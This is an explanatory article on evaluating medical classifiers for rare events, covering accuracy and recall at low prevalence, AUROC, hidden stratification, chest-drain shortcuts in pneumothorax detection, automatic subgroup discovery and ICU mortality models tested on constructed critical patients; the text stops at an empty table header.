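# Evaluating Medical Classifiers on Rare, Clinician-Annotated Events

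## Accuracy, recall and rare events

A medical classifier is a computer program that sorts patients into categories, usually by whether they have a condition or are about to suffer some event. It may analyze an X-ray for a collapsed lung, a heart tracing for a dangerous rhythm, or a hospital record for early signs of sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. To find out how well a classifier works, evaluators run it on cases whose true category they already know and count its errors. Often, clinicians have examined and labelled each case. The label that an evaluation takes as true is called the reference standard, whether or not it came from a clinician.

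Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is the most natural summary of its results, but it works badly when the event is rare. Most women who attend breast screening have no cancer, so a program can be right about nearly all the women and still miss many of the cancers.

### The confusion matrix

Take 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the event. The share with the event, here 1%, is the prevalence. In 80 of the 100 the event takes its typical form, and the classifier flags 95% of these. In the other 20 it takes an atypical form, and the classifier flags only 20%. Among the 9,900 patients without the event, the classifier correctly raises no alarm for 99%. It therefore finds 76 typical and 4 atypical cases, misses 4 typical and 16 atypical ones, and raises 99 false alarms. A confusion matrix sets these results out in four cells:

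| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 true positives | 99 false positives | 179 |
| No alarm | 20 false negatives | 9,801 true negatives | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of real events that the model flags, or 80 out of 100 in the table. Specificity is the share of event-free patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, or 9,801 out of 9,900. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real, or 80 out of 179 (about 45%). Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, or 9,881 out of 10,000 (98.8%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 57% here. Its calculation does not include true negatives.

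Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have true positives in the numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish them by what the user knows at the time. Recall is calculated among patients who turn out to have the event, and nobody knows who they are when the alarm sounds or fails to sound. Precision is calculated among alarms, which the clinician at the bedside can observe.

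### Accuracy at low prevalence

Accuracy follows from recall, specificity and prevalence alone. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, derive the relation for programs that predict the toxicity of chemicals, and the steps are the same for patients. Write p for prevalence, r for recall, s for specificity and N for the number of patients. Then p × N patients have the event, and the model flags r × p × N of them. The remaining (1 − p) × N do not have it, and the model correctly leaves s × (1 − p) × N of those alone. Add the two groups of correct results and divide by N:

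accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × s

So accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by prevalence. In the example, it is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.988. If the classifier's recall fell from 100% to zero, its accuracy would drop by one percentage point, about as much as if specificity fell from 99% to 98%.

A program that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero and a specificity of 100%. Its accuracy is 99.0%, which is higher than the working classifier's. Even if the classifier had perfect recall, its 99 false alarms would limit it to 9,901 correct results out of 10,000, only one more than the program that never raises an alarm.

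Accuracy can mislead when events are rare. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts an early example. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases. Finley had forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a recall of 55%, and given 72 false alarms. His forecasts clearly had some skill, but their accuracy was lower than that of never forecasting a tornado. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, gives the same warning about screening for rare conditions.

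The formula also explains why a test's accuracy can differ between groups of patients even when its recall and specificity stay the same. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, apply it to the exercise electrocardiogram as a test for coronary disease, with a recall of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. Accuracy is 89% in a group where 5% of patients have the disease, but 63% where 90% have it. In the first group, the test misses about 40% of the people with the disease, and a doctor who declared everyone healthy would have a higher accuracy, 95%.

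Precision also depends on prevalence and falls as events become rarer, so even a classifier with very high specificity can overwhelm ward staff with false alarms. If p is prevalence, r is recall and s is specificity, real alarms make up a share p × r of all patients and false alarms a share (1 − p) × (1 − s). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two. With recall at 80% and specificity at 99%, precision is 90% when one patient in ten has the event, 45% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

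One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Guesné and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy the model would have in a test set where exactly half the cases had the event. In the example, it is 89.5% for the classifier and 50% for the program that never raises an alarm, so it correctly ranks the classifier higher. But it doesn't show that the 16 patients the classifier missed were atypical, because recall is itself an average over all patients with the event.

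### Recall as an average over subgroups

Suppose the events fall into several subgroups, such as the typical and atypical forms of a disease. Each subgroup contributes its own recall times its share of the events:

recall = (share of subgroup 1 × recall in subgroup 1) + (share of subgroup 2 × recall in subgroup 2) + …

Overall recall for the invented patients is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80. That is respectable for many tasks, but it describes neither the typical cases, where recall is 95%, nor the atypical cases, where it is 20%. If the classifier missed all 20 atypical cases, overall recall would fall only to 76%, and accuracy would fall from 98.81% to 98.77%.

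Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave this problem its usual name, hidden stratification, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a class contains distinct subsets that nobody has labelled. Large subsets dominate the overall figures, so a weak result in a small subset goes unseen. An evaluator who has only the labels "event" and "no event" can compute the sum of the recalls on the right-hand side of the formula, but not the individual recalls.

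Recall is independent of prevalence only if the mix of events stays the same, so published figures for recall can differ because the test sets contain different mixes. The same classifier would have a recall of 95% on a test set that held only typical cases and 57.5% on one split evenly between the two forms. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) lists a lack of difficult positive cases among the pitfalls of test sets for rare events.

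### Thresholds and AUROC

Most classifiers output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. A recall figure therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at this threshold flagged 414 of the cancers and raised 164 false alarms. Its accuracy was only 79%, far below that of the invented classifier, but its recall was 95%, so a surgeon who fears missing a cancer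 would prefer it.

Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to describe a model without committing to a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every case with the event scores higher than every case without it.

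A good AUROC does not guarantee good recall at the threshold in use. One reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC of 0.91 unchanged. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so recall would be zero.

The second reason holds even when the scores are sound. Suppose that in the invented example a typical case outscores 99% of event-free patients on average, and an atypical case outscores 80%. Like recall, AUROC averages over subgroups according to their share of cases, so it is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 0.95, which most readers would call excellent. But a patient who outscores 80% of the 9,900 event-free patients still scores below 1,980 of them, and a threshold with 99% specificity flags only the top 99. To flag that patient, the hospital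 would have to accept twenty times as many false alarms.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of shifted scores in a Swiss breast-screening programme. They ran a commercial model, which scores each examination up to 100, on 22,673 mammographies from three makes of machine. Of the women screened, 130 had cancer. A single threshold of 23 gave an overall recall of 83.8%, but recall was 90.5% on both the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips machines. The model gave the Philips images lower scores, with a median of 28 for screen-detected cancers, against 75 and 74 on the other two makes. Only 35 of the cancers came from Philips machines, so the 65.7% is a rough figure, but the difference in scores is clear.

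Judged by accuracy, the model would have appeared to perform best on the Philips device, where it missed a third of the cancers. Its low scores on Philips images also meant few false alarms, and the published recall and specificity imply an accuracy of about 95% on that device, compared with 77% on the Siemens one.

Blum and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each device. Lowering it to 16 for Philips images raised recall to 77.1%, still well below recall on the other devices. The low scores on Philips images therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest apparently came from the model's poorer ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue on those images, which a new threshold cannot correct. The study chose its thresholds by maximising the Youden index (recall plus specificity minus one). Van Calster and colleagues reject this method because it treats recall and specificity as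 equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

The wider literature also shows a gap between AUROC and recall. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of models reading mammograms on their own and found an AUROC of 0.890. In the nine studies that allowed the calculation, recall was 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. They note that two systems with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold a screening programme uses.

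Some researchers conclude that AUROC is misleading for rare events and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUPRC is not generally better when events are rare, and they show that it can favour improvements in groups where the event is more common, at the expense of other groups. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks events above non-events, so it is a mistake to read it as recall.

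### Rare, dangerous and hard

People often confuse three properties of difficult medical cases, each of which can occur without the others. A case is rare if few patients are like it, dangerous if missing it does serious harm, and hard if it resembles cases of the other class so closely that a model, and often a clinician, struggles to tell them apart.

In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study of bone and joint X-rays, each labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the model detected a rare abnormality more reliably than a common one. Metal hardware, such as a surgical plate, was present in only 11% of cases, but the model's AUROC on it was 0.98, against 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease was the most common abnormality they examined, at 43%, but the model's AUROC on it was just 0.76. They judged the disease seldom dangerous, because it is rarely an unexpected finding and rapid complications are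 unlikely, so the low AUROC would worry few doctors.

In a study of hip fractures, a model's recall was only loosely related to how rare each type of fracture was. Recall was 98.1% on 643 fractures, but 90.0% for the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle and 91.1% for the 81 fractures of the femoral neck, which the study calls cervical. The rarest type by location, with 29 cases just below the bony prominences of the upper thigh bone, had a recall of 95.7%, so case counts alone would not have identified the subgroup with the lowest recall.

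Cases are usually hard because of something in the image or signal. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after allowing for breast density, race and age. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* found that a model missed more of the cancers that radiologists had rated less suspicious. At the same threshold, the model's recall was 88.7% in the moderate and high-suspicion groups and 41.2% in the low-suspicion group.

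Rarity, danger and hardness tend to coincide, so they are easily confused. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite the rough medical truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones, and suggest that weak results in small subgroups could therefore do disproportionate harm. But each property calls for a different response. Rarity makes a subgroup's recall difficult to measure, since a handful of cases gives an uncertain estimate. Danger affects where to set the threshold and which subgroups an evaluator should look at first. Hardness limits what any model can achieve with the information it has.

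### Training for the average

A model can also miss easy cases because of how developers train it. In standard training, a loss function assigns each example a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty. Each subgroup affects that average in proportion to its size. The 20 atypical patients are 0.2% of the 10,000, so an adjustment that reduces their average penalty by one unit lowers the overall average only if it raises everyone else's by less than 1/499 of a unit. If the increase would be larger, the algorithm sacrifices performance on the atypical patients.

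*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem to this effect. It considers two classes, each with a large and a small subgroup, that a straight line could separate almost perfectly. Ordinary training of a simple linear model instead produces a line that suits the large subgroups and cuts across the small ones. As the small subgroups shrink towards nothing, the model's accuracy on them falls towards zero, while a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off subgroup approaches 100% accuracy on every subgroup. Rarity alone can therefore be enough to ruin recall, even when the classes are almost perfectly separable. The theorem covers only one constructed family of cases, however, and does not imply that models do badly on every small subgroup; the metal hardware is a counterexample.

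One way to tell whether a model has neglected its weakest subgroup or the subgroup is simply hard to classify is to retrain with subgroup labels and see whether performance on it improves. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) report both outcomes in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*. On photographs of birds, where the background can mislead a model about the species, training with subgroup labels raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 60.7% to 90.7%, so the ordinary model had neglected those birds. On images of skin lesions, the labels made almost no difference, and AUROC for benign lesions photographed without a coloured patch rose only from 0.922 to 0.923.

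Subgroup labels seldom exist. Sohoni and colleagues instead used an algorithm to group similar cases and treated each group as a subgroup. Across their four tasks, this cut the error in the worst subgroup by 22% on average, compared with 51% with true labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the subsets on which imaging models fail often do not match the patient and scanner details available to developers, so hospital records do not make up for the missing labels. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to look at the cases the model missed and recognise what they have in common.

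## Chest X-rays: collapsed lungs without a chest drain

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can quickly become life-threatening. Doctors usually find it on a chest X-ray, so treatment has to wait until someone reads the image, and hospitals often have long queues of unread X-rays. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) trained classifiers to pick out the urgent cases so that a radiologist could read them first.

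The usual treatment for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a chest drain, a tube between the ribs that lets the air out. Hospitals keep taking X-rays to check that the lung is re-expanding, and radiologists still report a pneumothorax while some air remains. A dataset labeled from these reports therefore puts treated and untreated patients in the same class. An alarm is of little use to a patient with a drain, because a doctor has already diagnosed and treated the pneumothorax. It could save a patient whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, and who therefore has no drain on the X-ray.

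### The drain audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found out how much this matters by looking at the mistakes of a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known network for reading chest X-rays. The images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had labelled them for 14 conditions by searching the radiologists' reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) had already looked through about 700 images from this collection and the bone and joint collection and found examples of hidden stratification among other problems with the labels.

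For the audit, the same radiologist reviewed the model's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that pneumothoraces without a drain were unusually common among the misses. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. Cheplygina et al. (2023), who later received these labels, report in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* that they cover 1,592 images.

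| | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall at 50% specificity | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| Precision | not given | 90% | 60% |

The overall AUROC closely matched the published figure for the original network, so the standard evaluation gave no cause for concern. The recall figures apply to a very lenient threshold, at which the model wrongly flagged half of all patients without a pneumothorax. Even at that threshold, it missed 15% of untreated cases and 1% of treated ones.

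The gap in precision is weaker evidence because treated cases outnumbered untreated ones by four to one, which alone lowers precision on untreated cases. If the model had found both kinds equally well and raised the same false alarms, precision would still have dropped from 90% on treated cases to about 69% on untreated ones.

The overall figures also don't quite fit the subgroup figures. If 80% of cases were in the drain group, the weighted averages would be about 0.91 for AUROC and 96% for recall. The published values fit a share nearer 60%. Either the share was lower than stated, or the analysis compared each group with a different set of event-free images. This mismatch is too small to account for the 0.17 difference in AUROC between the groups, but it makes the exact size of that difference less certain than two decimal places imply.

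### Shortcut features

Training rewards a network for matching the labels, whatever features it uses. The direct sign of a pneumothorax is often a faint line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall. A drain is easier to see because it is a dense, sharply outlined tube. If most of the positive images contain a drain, a network can get most of them right by looking for drains. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it goes together with the label in the training data but is not the condition itself. This shortcut is especially harmful because it leads the model to pick out patients who have already been treated.

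The shortcut may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference. A cleaner test would use X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax, because a network that relied on drains would produce false positives on them.

The cause of a missed collapsed lung makes no difference to an untreated patient, but it affects the remedy. Better training can remove a shortcut, but it may not make a faint line visible. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a prototype trained partly on outlines of the detached lung lining, which show the network where the evidence is. Researchers still often use drains to test for shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) does this with MedCLIP, a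 model that learns from medical images and text together.

### Rarity and wrong labels

Researchers can't vary one cause at a time in patients' X-rays, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also experimented on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs. Its 20 broad classes each contain five subgroups of equal size; dolphins, for example, are a subgroup of marine mammals. The researchers trained a network using only the broad class labels and measured its accuracy on each subgroup. In some classes, accuracy on the worst subgroup was more than 30 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole. When they randomly shuffled the subgroup labels within each class, the variance in accuracy between subgroups fell by 66% on average, so chance cannot account for most of the differences.

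They then made single subgroups rarer in the training data. Removing three quarters of the dolphins lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals only from 69% to 65%. Removing three quarters of the mountains lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 71%. In a separate experiment, they gave a quarter of a subgroup's training images a wrong class label, which lowered accuracy by 5 points on dolphins and 17 on mountains. Rarity and wrong labels can each reduce accuracy on their own, but the size of the drop varies considerably between subgroups.

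Wrong labels are likely to cluster in medical data too, because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. In the bone and joint collection, the original labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of degenerative joint disease cases. Some of the model's weakness on that disease may therefore come from wrong labels.

The hip-fracture model had an overall AUROC of 0.994, and its AUROC did not differ significantly between types of fracture, even though its recall was lower on subtle and femoral-neck fractures. An evaluator who compared subgroups by AUROC alone would have missed the lower recall.

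### Three ways to find a subgroup

The most direct method is to decide in advance which subgroups matter and have experts label the test set for them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, and used it for the hip fractures. It lets a profession agree on definitions before anyone sees a result. But labelling every image for every category takes experts a lot of time, and the method cannot reveal a subgroup that isn't on the list. A list of pneumothoraces by size and side would have left out the drain, which is not a property of the disease. New treatments can also make a list out of date by leaving new marks on the images.

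Some of that labelling may not need experts. It took a radiologist to notice that drains mattered, but a drain is much easier to spot than a small pneumothorax. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned to recognise drains, labelled X-rays independently and discussed their disagreements until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. Cheplygina et al. had non-experts label the tubes in 3,709 more images.

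In error auditing, which exposed the drain problem, an expert compares the cases the model got wrong with those it got right and looks for a pattern. This takes less work than producing a full set of labels and can reveal problems nobody expected, but it depends on what the expert happens to notice. Very rare subgroups are the most likely to be overlooked, because a subgroup with three cases in the test set can contribute at most three misses, however dangerous they are.

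In the third method, an algorithm does the first search. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, which its final layer uses to make a prediction. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering to divide the images of a single class into two to five clusters with similar lists, then looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist comparing the two would probably have seen the difference.

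The same procedure failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Degenerative joint disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, although the model was clearly weak on it. Clustering takes little expert time, but it can only separate cases that already differ in the network's internal representations, and an expert still has to interpret the clusters.

### A commercial network without the gap

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, 2021). The study tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Three specialist chest radiologists independently labelled 2,557 examinations. They could consult each patient's earlier and later images and any reports from CT scans, which show the chest in more detail. An algorithm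 combined their labels, giving more weight to the radiologists it estimated to be more accurate.

The study separated simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, which pushes the structures in the middle of the chest to the other side. For the simple form, AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without a drain. For the tension form, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998. The researchers treated a difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and no subgroup came close. The largest drop was to 0.968, for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright.

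| | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Seah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public copy of a research network | Commercial product |
| Findings labelled for training | 14, without drains | 124, with drains |
| Reference standard for pneumothorax | Software reading radiologists' reports | Three chest radiologists |
| Share of pneumothoraces with a drain | 80% | 61% (simple form) |
| AUROC, all cases | 0.87 | 0.981 (simple form) |
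| AUROC, no drain | 0.77 | 0.986 (simple form) |

Seah and colleagues credit the broad training, since a network trained to report drains as a separate finding should be less likely to treat them as a sign of pneumothorax. As circumstantial evidence, they note that body position, which produced the largest drop in performance, was the only subgroup feature they tested that was missing from the 124 training labels. However, a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. A direct test would train the same network twice, with and without the drain labels. The two studies differ in their networks, training data, test images and reference standards, so comparing them cannot show which difference closed the gap.

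At least 169 of the 280 test examinations with a drain showed no pneumothorax. A network that relied heavily on drains would have given many of these examinations high scores, so the very high overall AUROC is some evidence that this network did not.

The study's design limits the result in other ways. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so the study does not show how the program would perform at an unfamiliar hospital. Only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces had no drain, and each additional miss among the 65 would lower recall by 1.5 percentage points. The comparison also relies on AUROC, which did not reveal the uneven recall in the hip-fracture study. Annalise.ai, the program's maker, funded the work, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two.

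Both results can be right. The audit shows that a respectable overall figure can hide poor performance on untreated patients, and the commercial study shows that a network can detect pneumothorax without this weakness. A hospital choosing a third product could not tell from either study whether that product has the problem, and would need its results for patients without drains.

### Automatic discovery since 2025

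Later methods look for subgroups without any list or label. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, at the medical image computing conference MICCAI 2025) presents a simplified version of an earlier algorithm called DOMINO. A separate network, trained on ordinary pictures and captions, turns each image into a list of numbers. The algorithm uses these numbers and the tested model's scores to sort the images into 15 groups, each containing images that look alike and receive similar scores. The algorithm doesn't need the true diagnosis, so a hospital could also run it on new patients, but measuring recall within the groups would still require a reference standard.

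Nobody knows the true hidden subgroups in real data, so the researchers first added artificial ones. They put bright vertical lines on some chest X-rays and a hospital tag on others, placing both more often on images with the disease. A conventional analysis that was given only the lines missed the much larger differences in accuracy that the tags created. The algorithm's groups captured those differences, even though it had no information about either mark.

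They then tested the algorithm on real images. On chest X-rays that a model had checked for an enlarged heart, the algorithm repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. On photographs of skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with accuracy of only 5%. Almost all the errors in this group must have been false alarms rather than missed cancers, because so few of the lesions were malignant.

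A larger follow-up shows why it matters to report recall as well. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) again studied the detection of an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays, a tenth of them for testing. Recall ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded details such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray beam, but from 10% to 98% across the 15 discovered groups.

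| Group | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| Mostly heavier men | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| Images with high model scores | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| Many pacemakers, high model scores | 76% | 77% | 76% |

The model had its lowest recall in heavier men, missing about nine in ten of their enlarged hearts, but its accuracy for this group was above average. An evaluator who examined the least accurate groups first would have started with the images on which the model flagged nearly everyone, and might never have reached the heavier men.

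Some of this spread comes from the method. The algorithm uses the model's scores to form the groups, and a group of high-scoring images will have high recall and low specificity whatever else its members share. In the 2025 experiments, giving the scores more weight widened the differences between groups, and beyond a certain point the groups became less coherent. The range from 10% to 98% is therefore not directly comparable with the range for recorded details. The planted marks are better evidence that the method can find real subgroups.

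Bissoto and colleagues also tried to fix a weakness they had found. The model did poorly on one group of images, and they noticed pacemakers throughout that group. They retrained the model to do better on the group, without giving it any pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose slightly, from 70.0% to 73.2%, measured on no more than 200 images.

Several groups remained unexplained. Two had similar recorded characteristics, mainly tubes and other support devices, but recall differed by 24 percentage points between them. The researchers suggest sending patients in such groups to a specialist for review before anyone knows what those patients have in common.

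*Beyond Metadata* argues that groups of this kind may reveal a difference without showing clinicians what failed or why. Its method, CAPRA, estimates named characteristics from the image, such as the patient's age band or the image quality, and checks the estimates against a small set of images where these characteristics are known. The resulting groups are easier to interpret, but CAPRA can miss failures in much the same way as schema completion, because it looks for them only along the characteristics that somebody chose to include.

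### The best average model in a new hospital

Hidden subgroups can also mislead a hospital choosing between models. Earlier research found that models that do better on data like their training data usually do better in a new setting too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If this pattern held for every kind of patient, a hospital could choose the model with the best published average performance.

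In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,800 chest X-ray models. They trained the models on four public collections to detect any abnormality in an X-ray, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over all these images, the correlation between a model's accuracy in the old setting and in the new one was +0.86, as the earlier research would predict.

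They then used an algorithm, OODSelect, to search for a set of new images on which the relationship reversed. The algorithm starts from a table of which images each model classified correctly, and adjusts the selection to make the correlation as low as possible. On 55,000 selected images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher accuracy in the old setting tended to do worse on these images. The strong positive trend over the whole collection must therefore have come from the remaining 16,000 or so.

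An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers selected the images using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. It was still negative, though weaker when the two sets of models had entirely different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on random selections of images. Selecting the images that models most often got wrong brought it close to zero but did not make it negative, so the algorithm had not simply picked the hardest images.

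In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT news report from January (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's researchers, says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range covers several datasets, including photographs and online comments, and the upper end comes from the chest X-rays. A correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency among models and doesn't by itself mean that the best average model ranks last on the new data. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how many abnormal X-rays the models missed.

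The selected images differed from the whole collection in several ways, but these differences do not describe the affected patients clearly enough for a doctor to recognise who is at risk. The selected images more often carried the label "Pleural Other", for less common conditions of the lung lining (68% against 61%). The proportions of men and women, of racial groups and of images with support devices, a category that includes chest drains, also differed significantly.

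Vision-language models, which Salaudeen and colleagues used without training them for the task, did not follow the pattern and kept a correlation of +0.94 on the selected chest X-rays. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, since both settings may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar if the public images were in their training data. Few hospitals could train 1,800 models to repeat the search on their own patients, but the researchers have published the selected images, so developers can test new models on them.

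## Intensive care: mortality models tested on constructed critical patients

Labelling, error auditing and clustering can find weak subgroups only among cases already collected. If a test set contains hardly any patients who are breathing dangerously slowly, these methods will not show whether a model recognises them. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) created such cases by altering real hospital records, then tested whether models that predict death in hospital flagged them as at risk.

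### Data, models and threshold

The main records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) had turned it into a standard test for mortality models. The test has 21,139 stays of at least 48 hours, of which 2,797 (13.2%) ended in death. Each record tracks 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, over the first 48 hours, and the model predicts whether the patient will die before leaving hospital.

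The benchmark's test set has 3,236 stays, which would include roughly 400 deaths at that death rate. Few of those patients will have had any particular extreme reading. Pias and colleagues found that most measurements in the training data cluster around the middle of their range, with too few values in the critically low and high zones.

The study focused on three models. Logistic regression adds up 714 weighted summary statistics, such as the lowest heart rate in the last 12 hours. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the record hour by hour and carries information forward. A channel-wise LSTM processes each measurement separately before combining them, and has 20 times as many parameters as the standard LSTM.

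Each model outputs a probability of death, which Pias and colleagues first calibrated so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% would die. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, kept the three with the highest F1 score for deaths, and chose the one with the best balanced accuracy from those three. The threshold for the main vital-sign tests was 0.22, so a constructed patient counted as missed if the model predicted a risk of death below 22%.

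### Altering a healthy record

To build a patient with one abnormal vital sign, the researchers went through four steps:

1. Pick a "seed", a real patient who survived, whose average readings were all in the ideal range and whose readings fluctuated no more than usual.
2. Choose one vital sign and find its lowest and highest values in the whole dataset.
3. For each whole-number value in between, generate 48 hourly readings that vary randomly around it. Put these in place of the patient's own readings and leave everything else alone.
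4. Label the new record as a death if the readings stay in a zone that medical references describe as critically low or high.

Five seeds produced 7,075 records of this kind. Changing two vital signs together gave another 42,500, and changing more of them gave 126,950. The largest tests set six vital signs (both blood pressures, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature) critically high or critically low at once. A further 970 records varied only the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness.

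A hospital would need years to collect this many critical patients for experts to choose from and label. But a constructed patient has no observed outcome, so the label must be based on medical reasoning.

### Gradient ascent

The altered records described so far are abnormal in every hour. Pias and colleagues also used the LSTM itself to generate records of patients who start out healthy and get worse.

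Developers normally train a network by gradient descent. They calculate how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Gradient ascent on a patient record keeps the weights fixed and changes the readings to increase the loss. If x is the record, f(x) the predicted risk of death and η a small step size, the loss for a patient who survived is

L = −log(1 − f(x))

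and each step replaces x with

x + η × (gradient of L with respect to x)

The algorithm repeats this until the record approaches the boundary between predicted survival and predicted death. It could change only one vital sign in some runs and several in others.

The result was 12 records. In nine, one vital sign worsened: systolic blood pressure fell, breathing sped up or temperature fell. In the other three, oxygen saturation, temperature and diastolic blood pressure worsened together. Two doctors reviewed all 12 and agreed that the predicted risk should be high.

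This method favours the LSTM. For a seed patient who survived, the loss rises only when the predicted risk rises, so the algorithm searches for the changes that the LSTM responds to most strongly. The LSTM flagged eight of the 12 patients, while the other two models flagged four each. But the average risk it predicted for the patients it flagged was only 0.22 or 0.23, so a slightly higher threshold would have removed most of those flags.

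### Ordinary and constructed patients compared

Models of this type score well on ordinary test patients. *Memory-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2020) lists AUROCs of 0.855 for the LSTM and 0.862 for the channel-wise LSTM on this benchmark. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that logistic regression did worse than the LSTM models, though the difference was significant for only three of the six they tried.

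| | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
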